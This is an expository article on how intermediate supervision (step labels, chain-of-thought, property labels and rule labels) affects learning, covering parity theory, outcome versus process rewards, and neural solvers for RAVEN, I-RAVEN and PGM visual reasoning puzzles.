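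In a second version, the transformer works from its own intermediate results during training, although the loss still compares each one with the correct label. Early on, these results are mostly useless and introduce errors into the steps that depend on them. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that blocks each level of the tree until the level below produces informative results. The transformer then learns one level per update, so 32 hidden bits take five updates.

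The experiments used 64-bit strings with 32 hidden bits, 100,000 examples, and smaller, more realistic updates. Training on final answers alone made no progress, while teacher forcing and the version with the filter both solved the task. A version with step labels but neither teacher forcing nor the filter got many of the steps right, but its final answers never improved and training eventually became unstable. Labels for every step are therefore not always enough, because the model also needs reasonably good inputs to learn the later steps.

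Kim and Suzuki prove an exponential lower bound on the number of updates needed when a model is trained only on final answers, but this bound applies only if the number of examples is also exponential. Their bound for a polynomial number of examples is much weaker. For d bits and about d^15 examples, it rules out success only within about d updates.

### How many examples do the steps save?

The results so far mostly concern the number of updates, which measures computation. Supplying the steps might also reduce the number of examples a learner needs, even if it had unlimited computing power.

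Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this question in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A generator reads a string of tokens and adds the next one. Applying the same generator T times produces a chain of thought, and the last token is the answer. The learner knows which generators are possible and has to find one that gives correct answers. It sees either the whole chain for each training prompt or only the answer.

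If there are N possible generators, the same guarantee holds in both cases. The learner needs at most

(2/ε) × (log N + log(1/δ))

examples to have an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 32-bit parity, N is about 601 million, and its natural logarithm is about 20. Around 5,000 examples therefore guarantee 99% accuracy with 99% probability, whether or not the learner sees the steps. Hiding the chain adds no new candidates, and a candidate that often gives wrong answers will probably fail on one of the training examples.

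Seeing the chain can reduce the number of examples needed when the class of generators is infinite. The VC dimension, d, measures the complexity of such a class. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d × T when the chain is hidden and d × log T when it is visible. For some classes, growth proportional to T is unavoidable when the chain is hidden.

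*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example in which each generator has its own infinite secret sequence of bits. If the prompt matches the beginning of that sequence, the generator adds the next bit, and otherwise it adds a 0. With a chain of 100 tokens, the answer to a matching three-bit prompt is bit 103, and the answer to a matching four-bit prompt is bit 104. A learner that sees only answers gets one new bit from each, so it may need about 100 examples to cover prompts of 100 different lengths. A visible chain reveals all the bits it adds, so one long example also contains the answer to every shorter matching prompt.

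They also prove that with visible chains, the number of examples needn't depend on the length of the chain, as long as the VC dimension is finite. With answers only, the number can grow with length at nearly any rate between constant and linear, such as the square root of the length, depending on the class. They show that no single measure of a class's complexity can both identify all the cases of slower-than-linear growth and give a useful limit on the rate.

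The most recent result is in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026). The method trains several generators on random resamples of the data, requiring each to reproduce every chain in its sample, and then chooses each new token by majority vote. For a chain of 1,000 tokens and 99% confidence, 18 generators are enough. When tokens are bits, the method needs within a constant factor of the fewest examples possible, even though it must get the whole chain right, not just the answer. Li had already shown that learning a long chain requires no more examples than learning a single token, but with a method far too slow to use.

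All of these results assume that the training chains contain no mistakes and that one of the possible generators produced them. They don't establish how much a learner gains from worked solutions that contain errors, or from solutions by several people who solve the same problem in different ways.

### The saving in computation

Even when visible steps save little or no data, they can make learning much faster. A chain of T tokens splits into T ordinary examples, each consisting of the string so far and the next token. The 8-bit parity example gives three:

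- 10110010 leads to 0;
- 101100100 leads to 1;
- 1011001001 leads to 1.

Learning from visible chains is therefore no harder than ordinary next-token prediction with T times as many examples. When the chain is hidden, the learner must find a generator that produces the right last token without seeing any of the tokens in between.

Joshi and colleagues make this precise for one of the simplest generators, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is large enough. With visible chains, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds suitable weights in polynomial time. With answers only, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than guessing, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. This assumption holds if well-known ciphers such as RSA are secure. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to d² in both cases, so they conclude that the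 main advantage of seeing the chain is "computational, rather than statistical".

Labels for every gate of a circuit make all polynomial-time functions learnable, but the number of examples grows with the running time. Joshi and colleagues' final construction improves on this result by using the fact that a short program can run for a long time by repeating the same few instructions. They describe a class of generators that can imitate any such program, and show that the number of examples depends mainly on the program's length. Training time is still polynomial in the running time if the chains are visible.

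### When feedback on the outcome is enough

In reinforcement learning, a learner can receive feedback on each step or only on the outcome. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that in one common setting, using only outcome feedback increases the data required by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

The learner in this setting has a fixed record of earlier attempts, with every situation and action written down. With outcome supervision, the only reward on record is each attempt's total. The paper's method looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, and then uses it to fill in the missing rewards. When the learner evaluates a new policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, the resulting error is at most of the order of

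H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, N is the number of possible reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures how well the record covers the new policy. Polynomial growth can still be expensive, since by this formula ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as much data.

The totals limit how wrong the estimated step rewards can be, even though one step's reward could be too high and another's too low by the same amount. Many attempts pass through the same situation after different beginnings. If the errors before that point varied between attempts, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. The remaining errors can therefore cancel only in a consistent way, which does little harm when the learner compares policies.

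This argument depends on C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the record contains that action in the same situation. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, where the situation depends only on the step number. If the recorded actions were random and the new policy always takes the first action, C is 2, because the record contains that action half the time. But the new policy's full series of 20 actions would appear in only about one in a million recorded attempts.

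Language models are much closer to the second case. Their situation is usually the whole text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and C can grow exponentially with the number of tokens. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges this in its discussion of training on human preferences. The theorem still holds for such models, but its guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

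Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data by trying things out. They again found that outcome feedback is nearly as good as step feedback if a similar coverage condition holds, though it requires roughly H times as many attempts.

They also found a two-step problem where the difference is exponential. Its rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need a number of attempts that grows roughly with d². With only the total reward, every algorithm needs exponentially many attempts, because the task becomes as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat except near one unknown direction. When coverage is poor, outcome feedback can therefore require far more data, not just more computation.

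### Why the results are compatible

The exponential gap for parity is compatible with the near-equality in reinforcement learning because the two results measure different things. The parity theorem counts gradient descent updates, while the equivalence theorem counts recorded attempts and assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function, however long the search takes.

A task can require little data and still be hard to learn by gradient descent. Suppose a model reads a 32-bit string, guesses the parity of a hidden set of its bits at random, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. There is one step with two possible actions, so C is 2, and there is one possible reward function for each of the 601 million hidden sets. By the formula above, the data needed depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 20. The record of guesses and rewards therefore contains enough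 information, but a network trained on it by gradient descent gets the same weak signal as before. For 256-bit strings, there are about 6 × 10^75 possible sets, so trying them all is impossible, although Gaussian elimination would still work.

The learner also has different information in the two theorems. In the parity theorem, the learner without labels sees no intermediate results. In the reinforcement learning theorem, outcome supervision hides only the rewards for individual steps, and the learner still sees every action. Its data is more like a set of complete worked solutions, each with a single overall mark, than a list of answers.

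*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* suggests that if step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is the limits of current algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes. This is correct for parity, but the steps are still just as valuable to someone who trains networks by gradient descent.

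## How can a model solve a puzzle by predicting properties?

RAVEN's object labels can serve as intermediate targets, as the step labels did for parity. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec used the object labels to train the Abstract Compositional Transformer, a network that describes the missing panel. A fixed rule then picks the candidate closest to that description.

### What the network predicts

The description of a panel has 101 variables. One variable names the layout, such as a single object in the centre or a three-by-three grid of objects. RAVEN's seven layouts have 25 places for objects in total, so 25 variables record whether each is occupied. The remaining 75 give the colour, size and type (triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon or circle) of the object in each place.

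Most of these variables don't apply to any given panel. In a layout with four places, two of them occupied, 11 variables are relevant: the layout, the four occupancy variables and three properties for each of the two objects. The number ranges from 5 for a single centred object to 37 for a full grid of nine. The loss excludes the irrelevant variables, so it doesn't penalise the network for any colour it predicts for an object that doesn't exist.

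For each variable, the network outputs a probability for every possible value, such as 90% for "square" and 8% for "pentagon". Training penalises it for giving the true value a low probability. The loss treats the values as unrelated categories, so it penalises labelling a square as a triangle just as much as labelling it as a circle.

### From pixels to properties

The first part of the network is an image tokeniser, which turns pictures into tokens. A token here is a list of 128 numbers that describes part of an image. The tokeniser is a convolutional network, a type that detects local patterns, and it had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec tried three versions:

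- *Panel* processes each of the nine panels separately and produces 81 tokens.
- *Task* processes the whole grid as one picture and produces 64 tokens.
- *Row* stacks the three panels of each row as if they were the red, green and blue channels of one colour photograph, and produces 27 tokens.

In the Row version, the network receives the pixels at each location from a row's panels together, so it can compare those panels starting in its first layer.

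Next, a four-layer transformer updates every token using information from all the others, so the contents of one panel can affect the prediction for another. The program then splits the output into nine groups of tokens, one for each panel, and a small network converts each group into the 101 variables. The network is not given the four RAVEN rules, and only the stacking in the Row version indicates that the rules apply along rows.

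When Kwiatkowski and Krawiec replaced the transformer with five fully connected layers, the Row version predicted every relevant property of the missing panel in fewer than 1% of puzzles, compared with 75.4% for the transformer after the same kind of training.

### Training by hiding panels

In the first phase of training, the program puts the correct answer in the empty cell and hides one of the nine panels at random. The network has to output the properties of all nine panels, so it must read the eight visible ones and infer the properties of the hidden one. The program hides only one panel at a time because hiding two could leave a puzzle with several valid solutions. After 200 passes through the data, a second phase begins and lasts up to 30 passes. In this phase the program always hides the last panel, as in the real test.

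Of the 70,000 puzzles, 42,000 were for training, 14,000 for choosing the best version of each model during training, and 14,000 for the final test. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles in which the network predicted every relevant property of the missing panel correctly:

| Version | Only the last panel hidden | Random panel hidden | Random, then last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1.5% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
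| Task | 18.9% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| Row | 20.6% | 75.4% | 77.6% |

This is a strict measure, since one mistake among as many as 37 properties counts as a failure. The best model got 96.5% of individual properties right.

Models trained only on the last panel did far worse, even though they were tested only on that panel. They could read the visible panels well enough. The Row version described 84.0% of them perfectly, compared with 87.9% after the full training, so its main weakness was working out what the rules implied for the missing panel.

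Kwiatkowski and Krawiec think random hiding helps because the network has to find patterns that hold across the whole grid. To fill in a first or middle panel, it must apply a rule in a different direction than it would for the last panel. Random hiding also provides more practice, since each of the 42,000 training puzzles becomes nine exercises, for a total of 378,000. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

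### Choosing the closest candidate

The network runs nine times on each puzzle to choose an answer. The first run hides the last cell and produces the prediction. The other eight runs each place a different candidate in the cell and produce a description of it. The rule, which training doesn't change, calculates the distance between the prediction and each description, using only the properties relevant to that candidate. It then picks the candidate with the smallest distance.

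In the example puzzle with the black square, suppose that the correct size is 0.7 on RAVEN's scale. The network predicts a square with probability 0.90. It gives size 0.7 a probability of 0.70 and size 0.6 a probability of 0.25. For colour, it gives black 0.80 and grey 0.15. Three of the candidates are:

- A, a black square of size 0.7;
- B, a black square of size 0.6;
- C, a grey square of size 0.7.

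If the network reads all three candidates with certainty, each property adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the candidate's value. A probability of 0.90 adds 0.1, while 0.15 adds 1.9. This example leaves out the layout and the occupied place, which are the same for all three candidates, and some weights that make certain properties count slightly more than others.

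| Candidate | Type | Size | Colour | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The rule picks A. It would still pick A if the prediction were less confident, as long as size 0.7 remained more likely than 0.6 and black more likely than grey. But if the network misread B's size as 0.7, B's description would match A's and the two would tie.

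### How the candidates can give away the answer

*Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that the shortcut in RAVEN, which reveals the answer from the candidates alone, comes from how the program makes the wrong candidates. Each one is a copy of the correct panel with one attribute changed. In the example puzzle, two of the seven wrong candidates might have the wrong colour, three the wrong size and two the wrong shape. Six of the eight candidates would then be black, five would have the right size and six would be squares. The correct answer is the candidate with the most common colour, size and shape.

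Hu and colleagues trained two networks on the candidates alone. CoPINet, which is designed to compare the candidates with one another, scored 94.2% without the grid and 91.4% with it. ResNet, a standard image recognition network, scored 71.9% without the grid and 53.4% with it.

To remove the shortcut, Hu and colleagues kept the grids and correct answers but made new wrong candidates. Their method picks three attributes and one alternative value for each, then uses all eight combinations. For example, if the candidates are black or grey, size 0.7 or 0.6, and square or circle, each value appears in exactly four of them, so choosing the most common values doesn't reveal the answer. On the resulting dataset, I-RAVEN, CoPINet scored 14.2% without the grid, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, and 46.1% with it.

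The Abstract Compositional Transformer can't learn the shortcut because its training data includes no wrong candidates. At test time, it makes its prediction before receiving any candidates, then describes each one without access to the other seven. NVSA, the system by Hersche and colleagues, also predicts first and compares afterwards, and it scores similarly on RAVEN (87.7%) and I-RAVEN (88.1%).

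A model can also avoid the shortcut without predicting properties. Hu and colleagues' own network, SRAN, learns to choose a panel directly, but it scores each candidate separately by checking whether that candidate makes the last row follow the same rules as the first two. SRAN's scores on the two datasets were almost identical, at 60.7% and 60.8%.

### How well it chose

The next table shows how often each version of the Abstract Compositional Transformer chose the correct panel after full training. The middle column shows the results of a separate check, in which Kwiatkowski and Krawiec replaced the network's descriptions of the candidates with the true descriptions from the puzzle generator.

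| Version | RAVEN | RAVEN, true candidate properties | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46.9% | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Task | 97.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Row | 82.8% | 95.9% | 88.5% |

Kwiatkowski and Krawiec compared their results with the best earlier ones in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's 2022 survey. The best earlier result on RAVEN was 94.1%, and people scored 84.4%. On I-RAVEN, one earlier method scored 96.8%, higher than the Task version. These comparisons date from 2024 and use results from 2022 or earlier, so they don't establish what the best systems can do now.

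The I-RAVEN result is stronger evidence of reasoning than the RAVEN result, because the Task version lost less than two percentage points on I-RAVEN, where the shortcut doesn't work. On RAVEN, the old record of 94.1% was no better than what CoPINet achieved without the grid, so beating that record alone shows little about reasoning.

The Panel and Row versions did better on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. Both datasets have the same grids and correct answers, so the network's predictions for them are identical, and the difference must come from the wrong candidates. This is probably because a single misreading is less likely to make a wrong candidate look right in I-RAVEN. All seven wrong candidates in RAVEN differ from the answer in one attribute, but only three do in I-RAVEN, where three others differ in two attributes and one differs in three.

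### Why the best predictor was not the best chooser

The Row version predicted the missing panel slightly better than the Task version, but it chose correctly in only 82.8% of puzzles, compared with 97.0% for the Task version. It chose worse because it described the candidates much less accurately, getting every relevant property right for only 58.8% of them, compared with 76.0% for the Task version. With the candidates' true properties, it would have chosen correctly in 95.9% of puzzles.

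Many of these mistakes made two or more candidates look the same. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec also ran a simpler version of the rule, which takes the most likely value of each property and counts the mismatches. With the Row version's descriptions, the correct candidate had the fewest mismatches or tied for the fewest in 95.4% of puzzles, but it had the fewest without a tie in only 33.5%. With the true descriptions, it had the fewest without a tie in 94.0%.

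They suggest that the Row version has trouble because it treats the last panel of a row as one of three colour channels. When a candidate replaces the neutral image in the last cell, a whole channel changes, whereas in the Task version only a ninth of the picture does. This can't be the full explanation. During random hiding, the last cell contained a real panel about eight times out of nine, yet a Row version trained only this way chose correctly in just 79.2% of puzzles.

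There may be another reason. Whenever the last panel was visible in training, it was the correct answer, so the network could predict its properties from the rest of the grid while relying little on the panel itself. When a wrong candidate fills that cell, the network's predictions may partly match the correct panel instead. This would produce ties like those in the Row version, but nobody has tested it. One way to test it would be to train on some puzzles with a wrong panel in the last cell, labelled with that panel's true properties.

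The Task version chose more accurately with its own descriptions (97.0%) than with the true ones (95.4%), presumably because it makes some of the same mistakes when predicting a panel as when describing it. If it tends to overestimate a certain size in both cases, the prediction and the description still match.

Kwiatkowski and Krawiec want to train the choosing rule so it can adapt to misreadings. That might help the Row version, but training the rule on RAVEN's own wrong candidates could teach it the shortcut that the current design avoids.

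### What the mistakes look like

When a model predicts properties, researchers can draw the panel it predicts and its version of each candidate, and compare them with the real panels. An ordinary network that chooses a panel gives only a score for each candidate.

In one of the puzzles that Kwiatkowski and Krawiec show, both the Row and the Task version predicted the missing panel perfectly, but the Row version still chose the wrong candidate. It misclassified a square in candidate 8 as a triangle, which made candidate 8 look the same as candidate 7, the correct answer. The underlying probabilities still differed slightly, and those for candidate 8 were closer to the prediction. The Task version described candidate 8 more accurately and chose candidate 7.

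A second puzzle has more objects and more complicated rules. Both versions correctly predicted which places were occupied but made mistakes about sizes, colours and some shapes. The Task version still chose the correct panel, because the prediction only has to be closer to the correct candidate than to the other seven. Across all puzzles, the Task version chose correctly in 97.0% but predicted every relevant property correctly in only 75.6%, so in at least 21% it found the right answer with at least one property wrong.

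Small mistakes were much more common than large ones. When the true shape was a square, the network was more likely to predict "triangle" or "pentagon" than "hexagon" or "circle", and its mistakes about size and colour followed a similar pattern. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec conclude that the network learned the order of the values, although the loss contains no information about it. They also expect it could handle new values, such as an octagon or an object smaller than any in the training data, but they didn't test this. Similar values look similar in the pictures, which might be enough to explain the pattern even if the network hasn't learned a general concept of order.

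These examples show which part of the system made a mistake, but not what rule, if any, the network used to reach its prediction.

### How much did the property labels help?

The network had to learn the rules itself, but it didn't have to discover that shape, size and colour matter, because the puzzle generator supplied those subgoals. A final answer is one number from 1 to 8, while the property labels for a puzzle's nine panels provide at least 45 relevant values, and as many as 333 when each panel has a full grid of nine objects.

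Kwiatkowski and Krawiec didn't train the same network to choose a panel directly, so it isn't clear how much the property labels contributed. The tokeniser's earlier training on photographs, the transformer and the random hiding may all have helped. The network did poorly when only the last panel was hidden, so property labels aren't enough by themselves.

SCL, a much smaller network, came close without them. It has about 137,000 weights and reached 95.0% on I-RAVEN when trained only on final answers. The Task version has about 11 million weights and reached 95.4%. The method that scored 96.8% is also based on SCL and adds training on rule labels and altered copies of the puzzles. But SCL's own result seems to depend on how it is trained. When Hersche and colleagues retrained it separately for each layout, it averaged about 84% on I-RAVEN.

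A difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance, because Kwiatkowski and Krawiec trained most configurations only once. They trained the best ones three times and report the averages on RAVEN with 95% confidence intervals. The Task version averaged 96.5%, plus or minus 1.1 points, which is still above the earlier record of 94.1%. The Row version averaged 84.7%, plus or minus 6.3 points, which is clearly worse than the Task version. They give no confidence intervals for I-RAVEN.

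One clear advantage of the property labels is that they make it possible to locate mistakes. Without a separate measure of how well the network described the candidates, the Row version would have looked simply worse at reasoning.

### PrAE: given the rules, not the properties

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) took nearly the opposite approach with PrAE, the system in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*. PrAE also predicts a description of the missing panel and picks the closest candidate. But its designers programmed in the possible rules, and they trained it with the correct rule for each attribute and no labels for the objects in the pictures.

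A small network scans each panel and estimates, for every region, whether it contains an object and what type, size and colour the object has. From these estimates, the system calculates probabilities for the whole panel, such as the chance that it contains three objects. The rest of PrAE is a fixed symbolic reasoner. It calculates how likely a rule is by taking every combination of values in the eight visible panels that obeys the rule, multiplying the probabilities within each combination, and adding the products.

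The reasoner then applies the most likely rule to the last row. Suppose the rule is that the third panel has as many objects as the first two combined. The answer has four objects if the first two panels have one and three, two and two, or three and one. The reasoner adds the probabilities of these three cases, does the same for every other possible total, and compares the resulting probabilities with each candidate answer.

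PrAE could in principle learn from final answers alone, because the reasoner passes a training signal back to the vision network. But Zhang and colleagues had trouble training it this way, because the vision network's early output was meaningless and gave the reasoner no useful input. They added an auxiliary loss for the correct rules and split training into three stages. The vision network first learned to tell objects from empty space, then learned type, size and colour, and finally trained on everything together.

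PrAE was trained on a single layout, a two-by-two grid, and tested on all seven. It averaged 65.0% on RAVEN and 77.0% on I-RAVEN. The next best network in the same test scored 29.1% on I-RAVEN. These figures aren't comparable with those of the Abstract Compositional Transformer, which was trained on all seven layouts. Among the layouts it hadn't seen in training, PrAE solved 97.4% of I-RAVEN puzzles with one object above another, but only 45.6% of those with a three-by-three grid. The grid puzzles are harder because small uncertainties about many objects add up to a large uncertainty about the rule.

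PrAE often found the right rule even when it read the objects poorly. For single centred objects in I-RAVEN, it got the size right only 69.1% of the time but identified the size rule in 99.0% of puzzles. This is possible because some mistakes don't affect the rule. For example, if the network reads every size as one step too large, the predicted sizes still increase steadily when the true sizes do.

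PrAE's reasoner is also slow when there are many objects. When Hersche and colleagues gave it the true properties of every object and let it search all the combinations, it took 10.7 days to solve 2,000 puzzles with the three-by-three grid, while NVSA's reasoner took about an hour. PrAE normally skips some combinations to save time. With the true properties, this shorter search still solved at least 94% of puzzles in every layout. But when Hersche and colleagues retrained the complete system, it scored only about 71% on I-RAVEN, so most of its mistakes probably come from reading the pictures.

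Zhang and colleagues list the need for built-in rules as one of PrAE's limits, and say that an ideal method would work out the rules by itself. The Abstract Compositional Transformer comes closer to this, but it needs labels for the properties, which PrAE learns without labels.

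## Does naming the rules help a model generalise?

A label can also name the rules of a puzzle instead of the objects in its pictures. Barrett and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to name the rules also gets better at puzzles unlike those in its training data. Their dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), has 1.2 million training puzzles and lets researchers control how the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles.

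A rule in PGM combines a relation, a kind of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute, as in [progression, shape, colour]. There are five relations:

- *progression*: the value increases along the row or column;
- *XOR*: the third panel has whatever appears in exactly one of the first two;
- *OR*: the third panel has whatever appears in either of them;
- *AND*: the third panel has only what appears in both;
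- *consistent union*: the same three values appear in every row, in any order.

Some combinations don't make sense, which leaves 29 possible rules. Many puzzles contain distractors, such as random variation in the shapes' size when no rule concerns size.

The dataset comes in eight versions. In the ordinary one, training and test puzzles follow the same kinds of rules. Two test new combinations. One keeps four of the 20 possible pairs of attributes apart during training, and the other does the same for 40 of the 400 possible pairs of rules. Three test new rules by leaving seven of the 29 rules, every rule about the colour of shapes, or every rule about the type of lines out of training. The last two test new values of colour and size. In the interpolation version, the network trains on every second value and is tested on the ones in between. In the extrapolation version, it trains on the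 lower half of the scale and is tested on the upper half.

### WReN and its extra target

Barrett and colleagues designed a network for these puzzles called the Wild Relation Network, or WReN. A small convolutional network first turns each panel into a list of numbers and adds a tag for its position. WReN then takes the eight panels of the grid together with one candidate and calculates

score = f(sum of g(a, b) over all pairs of panels a and b),

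where f and g are small networks that it learns. It repeats this for all eight candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Because g always receives two panels at once, comparing panels is built into the design. WReN solved 62.6% of ordinary test puzzles, while the image recognition network ResNet-50 solved 42.0%. A ResNet-50 that received only the candidates solved 22.4%, somewhat above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

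The extra target, or "meta-target", is the 12-bit string that marks which objects, attributes and relations occur in any of the puzzle's rules. Barrett and colleagues trained WReN with the weight β of the extra loss set to 0 and to 10. The next table gives the results on test puzzles and on "familiar" puzzles, which are new but follow the same kinds of rules as the training data.

| What is new in the test | Familiar, β = 0 | Familiar, β = 10 | Test, β = 0 | Test, β = 10 |
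|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary test) | 63.0% | 77.2% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 73.4% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Pairs of rules | 63.9% | 74.5% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Values in between | 79.0% | 92.3% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Rules | 63.4% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Rules about line type | 59.5% | 78.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Rules about shape colour | 59.1% | 85.2% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
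| Values beyond the range | 69.3% | 93.6% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Naming the rules improved accuracy on familiar puzzles in every version, by about 11 to 26 points, and on the ordinary test by 14 points. Among the tests with something new, accuracy improved a lot only on those that combined familiar parts in new ways. It rose by at most two points on tests with new rules and fell slightly on extrapolation.

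Even for new combinations, the network didn't become much better at transferring what it had learned. With new pairs of attributes, accuracy rose by 26.7 points on familiar puzzles and 24.5 points on test puzzles, so the gap between them grew by 2.2 points. With new pairs of rules, the gap shrank from 22.0 points to 18.2. The benefit seems to come mostly from learning the training puzzles better, in a way that carries over to new combinations of the same parts.

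Other networks show the same pattern. In results collected by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, the extra target raised the accuracy of SCL, the small network from the previous section, from 40.8% to 79.6% on new pairs of attributes, but only from 85.6% to 87.1% on the ordinary test. MXGNet, a graph network, rose from 33.6% to 69.3% on new pairs of attributes and from 19.9% to 20.2% on new rules. Unlike WReN and SCL, it also gained 19 points on interpolation.

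Unsurprisingly, names don't help with rules the network has never had to detect. In the version without rules about shape colour, the training puzzles contain coloured shapes, but their colour is either constant or random, so a network can name the training rules correctly without using it. The bits for "shape" and "colour" both occur in training, but never because of a pattern in the colour of shapes. For extrapolation, Barrett and colleagues suspect that WReN fails earlier, because it can't properly perceive values outside its training range.

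### Does the network use the rules it names?

WReN chose the right panel 87.4% of the time when its predicted meta-target was correct and 34.8% of the time when the prediction was wrong. The relation bits mattered most. Accuracy was 86.8% when they were right and 32.1% when they were wrong, compared with 79.5% and 49.0% for the attribute bits.

A difficult puzzle could make WReN both misname the rule and choose the wrong panel, so making both mistakes together does not show that it works out the rules and then applies them. Without the extra target, WReN solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size. If it can hardly tell two sizes apart, it will probably make both mistakes, even if neither output depends on the other.

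WReN's design rules out the simplest version of that conclusion. Its last layer has 13 units, which is consistent with one score and 12 bits. Unlike in a concept bottleneck, the score isn't computed from the bits, so changing a predicted bit by hand wouldn't change the chosen panel. Together with the overall accuracy of 76.9%, the figures above imply that WReN named the rules correctly in about 80% of puzzles. They also imply that it named the rules correctly but chose the wrong panel in about 10% of all puzzles, and named them incorrectly but chose the right panel in about 7%.

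The comparison between β = 0 and β = 10 is better evidence, because Barrett and colleagues changed the training and the answers improved. So learning to name the rules must have changed features that the score depends on. To test whether those features represent rules, someone would have to alter them and check whether the network then chooses the panel that fits the altered rule.

### Why the same idea failed on RAVEN

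In the paper that introduced RAVEN, adding a similar target for the rules and another for the layout of the panels lowered accuracy. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that four later papers on RAVEN and its variants reached similar conclusions. One of those papers introduced MXGNet, which gained so much from rule names on PGM, so the network's design can't fully explain why results differ between the datasets.

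One proposed cause is the way the code merges several rules. Suppose that in one PGM puzzle the colour of the shapes follows a progression and their size follows XOR. In another, colour follows XOR and size follows a progression. With the bits in the order shape, line, colour, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND, consistent union, the codes are:

| Rule | Code |
|---|---|
| Progression on colour | 101000010000 |
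| XOR on size | 100001001000 |
| *First puzzle, merged* | *101001011000* |
| XOR on colour | 101000001000 |
| Progression on size | 100001010000 |
| *Second puzzle, merged* | *101001011000* |

The two puzzles need different answers but get the same label, because the label lists colour, size, progression and XOR without showing which relation goes with which attribute. A network can therefore predict the label perfectly without working out these pairings, which it needs to choose the right panel.

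This should matter more in RAVEN. PGM puzzles average 1.37 rules, so at least 63% have only one, and the code for a single rule is never ambiguous. RAVEN puzzles average 6.29 rules. If four attributes could each follow any of RAVEN's four rules, there would be 256 arrangements, but a merged code, which records only which rules occur, would have just 15 possible values.

In earlier work, Małkiński and Mańdziuk replaced the merged code with a "sparse encoding" based on one-hot encoding, which gives each possible item its own bit. If each complete rule has its own bit, "progression on colour" and "progression on size" no longer share one, and the two puzzles above get different labels. They report that the sparse encoding overcomes the loss of accuracy on RAVEN because it provides a more accurate training signal.

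It is hard to tell how much the encoding contributed to the published gains. On I-RAVEN, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 57.1% for CoPINet, from 60.8% to 73.3% for SRAN and from 95.0% to 96.8% for SCL, but all three results combine the sparse labels with contrastive training and data augmentation. Contrastive training teaches the network to represent puzzles similarly if they have the same rules and differently if they don't. Data augmentation adds copies of the puzzles with every panel flipped, rotated or rearranged in the same way.

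The contrastive part can have a large effect by itself. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk added it to SCL with sparse labels on PGM, accuracy on interpolation rose from 54.1% to 70.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 87.1% to 71.1%.

PGM also provides some evidence against the ambiguity explanation. In the two versions that test new combinations, every puzzle has at least two rules, so merged codes should do the most harm there. Yet SCL did better with them:

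| What is new in the test | No rule labels | Merged code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of attributes | 40.8% | 79.6% | 63.6% |
| Pairs of rules | 64.5% | 76.6% | 64.0% |
| Rules | 27.0% | 23.0% | 30.8% |

Perhaps the merged code is useful despite its ambiguity because its parts are the right ones to learn. It may encourage the network to learn one general feature for "progression" and reuse it with any attribute, whereas the sparse code represents each combination separately.

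RAVEN's shortcut may also help explain why accuracy dropped there. A network that finds the answer by comparing the candidates doesn't need the rules, so learning to name them is a distraction. Something similar happened on PGM with the ResNet-50 that received only the candidates. Rule labels lowered its accuracy from 22.4% to 13.5%, close to guessing. A drop on the original RAVEN could therefore mean that a network relied less on the shortcut rather than reasoned worse. This can't explain a drop on I-RAVEN, where the shortcut doesn't work.

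### When an extra target leads to better features

An auxiliary loss affects the answer only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. It helps if it makes those parts compute something the answer needs. *GlucoPRISM*, a 2026 paper about models of blood glucose data, includes a simple check of this. The basic model scored 65.85, and training the extra outputs afterwards with the shared part frozen gave practically the same score, 65.53. The extra objectives made a real difference only when they could change the shared part, and then they made the results worse.

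*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested whether training a transformer on a second task could help it handle longer inputs in the first, and found that the second task helped more when its structure was closer to the first's. For addition, practice on sums without carrying helped more than practice on carrying alone, and practice on both helped most.

A subgoal can be useful without resembling the final answer, though. The correct panel in a Raven puzzle can be in any of eight places, and knowing that colour follows a progression doesn't narrow down which one. The rule helps only in combination with the pictures, just as a single bit helps determine parity only in combination with the other bits.

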